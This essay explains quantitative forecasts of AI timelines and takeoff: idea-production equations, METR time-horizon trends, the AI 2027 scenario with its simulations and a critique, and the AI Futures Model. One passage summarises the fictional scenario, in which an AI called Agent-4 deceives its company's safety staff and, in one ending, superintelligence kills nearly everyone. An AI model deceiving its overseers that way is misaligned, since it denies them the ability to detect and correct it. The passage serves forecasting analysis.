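# Quantitative models of AI timelines and takeoff, and how they compare with scenario forecasts

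## The question and the basic equation of AI progress

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. AI takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and AI far beyond human ability, and most of the debate about it concerns how long that period lasts. The automation of AI research connects the two subjects, because an AI system that does this research can help build its successor, which may do the research better still. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once machines could design better machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, allows that this feedback loop might only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, or that its gains might fizzle out.

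Forecasters count takeoff from different starting points. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which counts from when AI surpasses human researchers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also gives takeoff lengths that start earlier, when AI has taken over only the coding. A "two-year takeoff" can therefore mean different things depending on where it starts.

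### Trend lines, scenarios and models

The simplest forecast extends a measured trend. The most widely used trend is in the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed software professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks and ran each AI model about eight times on every task. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI spends on them. The AI still fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter.

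Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. This method is attractive because it needs no theory of why the trend exists, but it can't be used to predict when the trend will change. According to the AI Futures Project, slower growth in computing power or staff could slow progress, and AI that helps with research could speed it up.

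A scenario forecast is a dated story of one possible course of events. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who present it as one of many possible futures. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A scenario can include things nobody has an equation for, such as what governments do, and it is concrete enough to check against events. Daniel Kokotajlo's method, as the AI Futures Project describes it, is to write the scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, estimate how fast they are moving relative to the story, and shift the remaining dates to match. The story alone doesn't give a probability or indicate how far events might depart from it.

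A formal model consists of equations that relate the speed of AI progress to its inputs, plus values for the parameters. Users can draw each parameter from a range of plausible values and run the equations many times to get a range of dates. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, values such models mainly because anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see how the date changes. The group acknowledges that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses, so dates from such a model deserve no more trust than the values behind them.

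In practice, the three kinds mix. The AI Futures Model began with the time-horizon trend as one of its inputs, and its builders use their judgment to adjust its output to produce their forecast.

### What the models count

Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the computing power, or compute, needed to train a model to a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of that compute. By the paper's figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

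Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains on three times as many chips of the same type, for the same time, with methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. The concept lets a model put hardware and algorithms on one scale, but that scale depends on how ability is measured. Methods are more efficient if they reach the same level of ability with less compute, and "the same level of ability" has no meaning until someone picks a measure, as the AI Futures Project concedes. A different measure can give a different rate of progress.

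The Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) are two recurring milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the AC as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines the SAR as the point where the company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR must be able to do all the coding, but unlike an AC, it must also match the best human in research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to learn from them.

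Both definitions concern what a company would prefer if forced to choose, so a company could pass the AC point and still employ all its engineers. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between research that AI could do on its own at equal cost and research that companies have handed over to it.

The AI Futures Project usually treats artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the end of a takeoff. An AI counts as ASI if, at nearly every kind of mental work, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over a typical professional.

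### An equation for the production of ideas

Many of the formal models borrow their core from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was dissatisfied with earlier theories in which a larger research effort meant permanently faster growth, since the record of industrialized economies did not bear them out. His repair was an equation for the production of ideas. Applied to AI software, it reads:

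dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The two exponents are easier to grasp after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Lambda (λ) captures duplicated effort. When the number of researchers working at the same time doubles, some of them chase the same ideas and get in one another's way, so the speed of progress less than doubles. With λ at 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while a λ of 1 means that no work overlaps.

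Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, the rate at which a fixed team can grow efficiency falls by about 19% each time efficiency doubles. If β were zero, the team could sustain a constant percentage growth rate forever.

Historical estimates of β are above zero but vary widely. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives the example of computer chips, whose density grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s. By the end of the period, doubling chip density took 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start, which implies a β of about 0.2. For the productivity of the whole US economy, he estimates a β of roughly 3, assuming λ = 1.

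If β is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, efficiency growth slows down. It can hold steady only if research labour, L, keeps growing, and then efficiency rises in proportion to L^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research and written r, is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Under steady growth, r is the same for current and cumulative research input, because both double at the same pace.

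### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so labour equals compute times efficiency: L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A again,

(dA/dt) / A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute is held constant, whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the last exponent. If λ is larger than β (r > 1), growth gets faster as efficiency rises, because each improvement lets the same compute run more AI researchers, and their extra work more than offsets the increasing difficulty of the next improvement. If λ is smaller than β, the increasing difficulty outweighs the extra work and growth slows. If the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. A software intelligence explosion is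 progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with compute and human staff held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Existing efficiency affects further improvement both directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the labour it makes available, with an elasticity of λ. Progress accelerates only if the sum exceeds one, which means λ > β. They caution that elasticities can change, so acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration later.

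In the equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, then r = 2 and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last. If the two values are swapped, then r = 0.5 and each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long. Both cases assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.6 |
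|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 1.8 months | 78.0 months |
| All ten together | 56 months | 363 months |

Ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by about a thousand, take under five years in one case and thirty in the other, though both start at the same speed.

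In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, so infinitely many of them add up to a finite total of 12 / (1 − 0.81), or about 64 months when the ratio is not rounded. At that point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a starker version from 1985, in which every doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years.

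The equation can be useful even to people who don't believe efficiency can become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and he treats the infinity as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must break down before that point. In the example, efficiency would have to double about seven more times between months 60 and 63. Long before then, something the equation leaves out, such as the time it takes to train each new system, would become the main limit on progress. The 64 months are the longest the equation could apply, not a forecast.

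Ord also observes that the equation strictly describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the automated researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He therefore considers it something of a lower bound, since real AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But it is a lower bound only in that respect. The equation also assumes that AI can already do all of the research and that more of it is always useful, and both assumptions make the predicted progress faster.

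Ord uses r for the whole exponent in the growth equation, 1 + λ − β, but from here on r always means λ/β, the returns to software research. The two are easy to confuse because they pass one at the same point, but their values can differ. In the accelerating example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

The pace also depends on more than r. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling of efficiency takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the limit moves from 64 months to about 179. The AI Futures Project has a formula for the ratio between successive doubling times that uses only r. The formula is 2^(1/r − 1), which gives 0.71 when r is 2. But it applies to doublings of the speed-up that AI gives to research, and in the main example each of those spans about 1.7 doublings of efficiency.

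### When one task holds back another

Research combines many tasks, and AI may improve at some much faster than at others. Writing labour as a single quantity, L, leaves out these differences. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two processes, both necessary, whose compute requirements add up. Suppose each needs 50 units, for a total of 100. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55, making the whole about 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes the second process a hundred times as efficient, the total is still 50.5. Improving only the second process can never double overall efficiency, because the first still needs 50 units.

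This arrangement corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half. At an elasticity of zero, the slower process alone would set the pace, and the tenfold improvement would have no effect. At an elasticity of one, with the two processes equally important, the improvement would multiply the total by 3.2, and further gains would have no ceiling. If the two were perfect substitutes, it would multiply the total by 5.5.

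So when the elasticity is below one, a feedback loop that runs through only some of the tasks weakens as AI gets better at them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the easy component, then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other one too.

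## Trend extrapolation and the AI 2027 scenario

In the best-known account of where AI is heading, AI systems have improved exponentially for years, and the improvement will speed up once they can do AI research themselves. METR's time-horizon trend is the main evidence for the exponential improvement, and *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which both claims are true.

### Extending the trends

The simplest trend to extend is the growth in computing power used for training. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10^23 operations and that training GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10^25. This is a 67-fold increase in just under three years, or a factor of about 4.5 per year. In their scenario, the leading company then trains a model called Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. Extending this trend predicts the size of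 future training runs, but not what the resulting models can do.

The time-horizon trend measures ability more directly. Extending it requires a current horizon, a target and a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts with OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. Their target of one month of work, or 167 hours, is about 257 times as long, which is eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, the trend reaches the target 4.8 years after o1's release.

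Later estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period covered. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 196 days for 2019–2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings beyond that.

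| Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 3.6 times | February 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | June 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | January 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, a one-month horizon would arrive in November 2027 from the low end of that interval and in July 2026 from the high end. Kwa and colleagues noted that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on any constant error in the horizons. With fewer than four doublings left, however, the doubling time and the constant error matter about equally.

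METR published its newest measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the time horizon on the earlier chart doubled every four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

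### How far to trust the line

One argument for extrapolating the time-horizon trend is that it has held well so far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at different absolute levels. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

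Forecasters who rely on the long-run trend have also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the 2019–2025 trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks, and by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

Errors in the human times do not seem to account for the trend. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of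 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend. When METR changed its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

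Multiplying human time by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that it does, and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, which could account for some of the faster growth since then, but not all of it. Between February and November 2025, METR's estimates for Anthropic's models rose from 60 minutes (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5), all above that range. They doubled about every 113 days, though this figure rests on only two models.

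Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. If so, whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure used. A forecaster can avoid some of this difficulty by predicting only the horizon, but must then say what AI could do at a given horizon.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The times it records for humans to complete the tasks are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

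Extrapolated time horizons may be far longer than those in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. For the best models of September 2026, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the doubling time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the extrapolations are wrong about the growth rate for real work as well as the level, but a few months of data can't settle this.

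### If compute growth slows

One explanation for the recent speed-up is that AI companies have been putting more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If so, the speed-up should fade, because companies can expand this compute quickly only while it is a small part of their spending. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total spending. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth in time horizons, which it estimates at about tenfold a year, will slow from 2026 or 2027.

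The total may slow down too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what that would do to the trend. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation for the production of ideas. The research input, however, is compute for experiments instead of labour. When that input grows steadily, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the result is

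growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same methods. Horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute raised that figure to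 95%. The researchers don't consider two families decisive, and they estimated most of the horizons indirectly from other benchmarks.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time went from 7 to 14 months, a target four doublings away would arrive 28 months late and one eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

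These delays depend on the assumption that compute, rather than research labour, limits progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding human researchers changes nothing if their number grows at the same rate as compute, but automated researchers could multiply much faster. Kwa and colleagues expected that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. Compute growth could therefore slow within a few years of AI starting to speed up research, and a trend line cannot show which effect will be stronger.

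### The story of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicts that AI's help with research will outweigh the factors slowing progress. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. By late 2025, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and China responds by concentrating its own AI effort.

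In AI 2027, Chinese agents steal the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only about four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research. By September, Agent-4 is better at research than the human researchers, and the company's safety staff find evidence that it is deceiving them.

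A whistleblower makes this public in October, the US government steps in, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China. Superintelligence follows within months, and by 2030 it has killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds systems that are easier to monitor. Humans survive, and a small group controls superintelligent AI.

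Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

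Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario in August 2021. He got many things wrong but predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, large export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were later because their distributions had long tails. Superhuman AI could not arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades later, which pulls the median past that year. Someone can therefore consider 2027 the most likely year and still think superhuman AI will probably take longer.

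### The simulations behind the dates

The scenario came with five research supplements, two of which included simulations, one of timelines and one of takeoff. Jurkovic and Lifland published the code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* and invited others to run it with their own parameters. The timelines simulation estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding in AI research about 30 times as fast as people and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The group later adopted the Automated Coder, which has a different definition.

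The time-horizon extension method begins with METR's measurements. Each forecaster chose the 80% horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. The simulation extends the present horizon to that target and adds some months for the AI to become cheap. It then shortens the total time, on the assumption that AI speeds up research along the way.

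The forecasters preferred the second method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. The simulation then extends the time horizon to a lower target and adds estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder, such as the ability to handle larger and more complex software projects. With the forecasters' central guesses, the horizon step takes about 18 months and the other gaps about 24, before accounting for any help from AI.

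The separate takeoff forecast begins once a superhuman coder exists. For each later milestone, up to superintelligence, it divides the estimated time human researchers would need without AI by how much faster AI has made research by then. If a step would take people ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, the step takes six months. Jurkovic and Lifland acknowledge that they lacked time to include growth in training compute or uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. The range of takeoff lengths is therefore too narrow, and errors in the speed-up change the estimated length of every step.

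### A critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a detailed critique of the timelines code. The main target was the accelerating, or "superexponential", curve, to which each forecaster gave about 40% of the probability. In this version each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so the whole infinite series ends after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the horizon after t months is

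H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, just as efficiency does in the accelerating case of Jones's equation.

A curve like this can still be a fair approximation over a short period, as the critic accepts, and the simulation stops using it when AI reaches the target. But the target and the starting point have too little effect on the result. The times below exclude the further speed-up from AI's help with research and are based on a 2,000-hour working year.

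| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings from 15 minutes | Doublings of equal length | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

Lifland requires a time horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic does, but on the accelerating curve this adds only eight months to the forecast. AI's current time horizon also has little effect. If it were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter, AI would reach Jurkovic's target only 15 months later.

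A Reddit user ran the real simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder remained in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs without the accelerating curve depend on the starting point. The dates from the accelerating runs depend mostly on two parameters, the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, and the original model allowed no uncertainty in the reduction.

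The critic then ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. In the model, AI's contribution to research grows smoothly over time. The formula has the speed of research rising from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.1 at the start of the simulation, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster in 2022–2024. The supposedly exponential version of the model used the same formula, so it accelerated too. With the central parameter values, neither version matched METR's past measurements well, and the version designed to accelerate was worse.

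The critic fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the same 11 measurements. The curves matched the data almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. A better fit would therefore not have been enough to determine the forecast.

Lifland and Jurkovic had reasons to expect acceleration. Going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and growth had been faster in 2024. The critic replied that the faster recent growth could equally reflect a one-off gain or a new constant rate.

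A stronger reason to expect the trend to bend upwards is that AI able to do anything a person can do, given enough time, would have no upper limit on its horizon, and a trend that stays finite would never get there. Kwa and colleagues also make this point. But METR scores AI on whether it succeeds, not whether it beats people, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that is little help in forecasting the next ten doublings.

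AI companies used to wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it. If the early models were ready long before their release, improvement took longer than the release dates suggest, and the shrinking delay would be a reason to expect slower growth. The forecasters had instead counted it as a reason to expect faster growth, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The benchmarks and gaps model had a different weakness. The supplement showed a curve through RE-Bench scores that levelled off at a ceiling the forecasters had chosen, but the simulation code never used it. Instead, it took the forecasters' own ranges for when AI would match the best human score. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, much wider than the range from the curve. Lifland said the curve had "informed" the estimates. The critic first said the write-up left out these estimates, then withdrew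 the criticism after finding them in a table.

A widely shared graph of the accelerating trend was not output from the model either. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the code used 10%. Lifland plotted real simulation runs beside the graph and agreed that it did not represent them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked the critic, paid a $500 reward for the errors and promised to fix most of them. They did not accept that the errors undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the critique would not move their median much, but Lifland later thought it might move it significantly. An update dated May 2025 had already added uncertainty to the 10% reduction and moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder to 2030 under the preferred method. The update also put the probability of acceleration at some point at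 about 90%, though often after a delay, but the critic found this no better supported.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when the evidence is this thin. Lifland thinks a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters. The critic thinks each guessed parameter gives forecasters another way to get the answer they expected, and that plans should hold up under great uncertainty instead of relying on a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo challenged others to produce something better, and one reader asked what people should base their decisions on in the meantime.

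The critic argues convincingly that the model's early dates followed largely from the assumed shape of the curve, but this does not show that early dates are wrong. The critic drew six curves, each with some support from the data. On most of them, superhuman coders arrive within ten years, but the range runs from less than a year to never. METR's later estimate of 131 days per doubling since 2023 is close to the model's starting value of 4.5 months, although METR's figure is for 50% success. It remains unproven that each doubling takes less time than the last.

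### What a scenario can and can't do

The faults in the timelines code do not affect everything in *AI 2027*, because much of the story did not come from a simulation. For example, no equation produced the theft of Agent-2 or the decision to keep using Agent-4 despite evidence of deception. In the story, the theft narrows the American lead, which makes it harder for OpenBrain to stop. A model with a single parameter for the speed of research cannot represent such a decision. The tabletop exercises were a way to find such connections between events, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the work to the US military's war games over Taiwan.

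A scenario is also easier to check than a wide probability distribution over dates, which is compatible with almost any single year. AI 2027 gives figures for particular months, so Naam could compare its task lengths with internal company data and calculate that, at 80% success, they were more than 110 times too long. Critics can also identify the event where they think the story goes wrong, even if they have no opinion about λ or β.

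That detail makes the scenario less likely to come true, though it may well make it more convincing to read. If a story has ten turning points and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. The second ending helps a little, since it shows how one decision could change the outcome, but both endings share everything up to October 2027. Neither shows how the world would look if Agent-3 took five years longer.

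Readers can also easily mistake the story's date for the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the median "to prevent misunderstandings" in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The scenario had already drawn almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. The simulations made the story seem precise, although its authors had chosen a path earlier than their own median.

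Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to write competing scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. The call does not appear to have produced a scenario with specific dates and its own quantitative model. The quantitative responses instead included the critic's alternative curves, METR's simpler timelines model, and the simulation that the AI Futures Project built to replace its earlier model.

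## The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two simulations behind *AI 2027* with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, helped build the model.

The AI Futures Model describes a feedback loop. A company's staff and compute produce research, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Higher efficiency means more effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and improves its research taste. Both improvements lead to more research. METR counts 33 parameters in the model, but a handful of equations describe the loop.

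### The equations

The simulation allocates fixed shares of the company's compute to training, experiments and running AI coders. Total compute and the number of human staff follow separate projections.

The model divides coding into many tasks. The labour that goes into task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i × C_i

where H_i is human labour, C_i is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and η_i is the labour that each unit of this compute supplies. If AI can't yet do a task, η_i is zero. Once effective compute passes the task's threshold, η_i becomes positive and keeps rising, so AI goes on getting cheaper at tasks it has already taken over. Total coding labour is

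L = (average of G_i^(−2))^(−1/2)

The exponent of −2 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one third, which makes coding tasks weak substitutes. If AI does half of the tasks at negligible cost and all the engineers move to the other half, coding labour rises to 2.8 times its old level. It would only double if tasks could not replace one another at all. If AI does 90% of the tasks, coding labour rises to 32 times its old level. The model's figures are lower because AI is at first only somewhat faster than people at a newly automated task.

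The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%. Although a share can't exceed 100%, this ceiling lets the curve cross 100% at a finite level of effective compute, after which no coding task needs a person. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always have to do some tasks. METR finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, and its own eight-parameter simplification of the model never reaches full automation. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding tasks forever.

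Coding labour and compute together determine how much experimental work the company gets done:

X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, N is coding labour raised to the power 0.5, and a sets their relative weight. Both powers are below one because working in parallel has diminishing returns. The median estimate of ρ is about −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, so labour and compute are slight complements. Even unlimited coding labour can therefore speed up research only by a finite factor. The builders' 90% interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201.

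The remaining variable is research taste, T, which measures how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and in Lifland's December estimate the best researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. This average therefore rises slowly at first, then faster once AI's taste is better than every researcher's.

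A survey of 12 people gives this rule some support within the human range, but the model also applies it far beyond that range. Without the ceiling that the builders place on taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from each experiment, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

Taste and experimental work together drive algorithmic efficiency, A:

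dA/dt = T × X × A^(1−β)

This is Jones's equation for the production of ideas, with T × X as the research input. Taste multiplies everything else, so a chip shortage does not limit its effect the way it limits the effect of extra coders.

The loop was still weak in early 2026. The builders' median estimate was that AI helped coding at a leading company as much as having 1.8 times as many software engineers would. The square root of 1.8 is about 1.3, and the need for experiment compute reduces the effect further. With Lifland's parameters, AI made software research as a whole only about 1.1 times as fast.

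### From today to superintelligence

The first phase ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which in this model must match a present-day company's human coders while using 5% of its compute. To predict when this will happen, the model needs an estimate of the effective compute an AC requires. The original version based this estimate on METR's time horizons. Its builders estimated how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, matched this growth to the horizon trend, and extended the relationship to the horizon they thought an AC would need. Kokotajlo chose a horizon of three years of human work at 80% success, and Lifland chose about 125 years.

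The model uses the horizon only to set the effective compute needed for an AC. The builders then fit the automation curve so that it crosses 100% at that level of compute and matches AI's present contribution to coding.

The second phase runs from the AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must match the best human researcher's taste using 1% of the company's compute. The length of this phase depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips are scarce, how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

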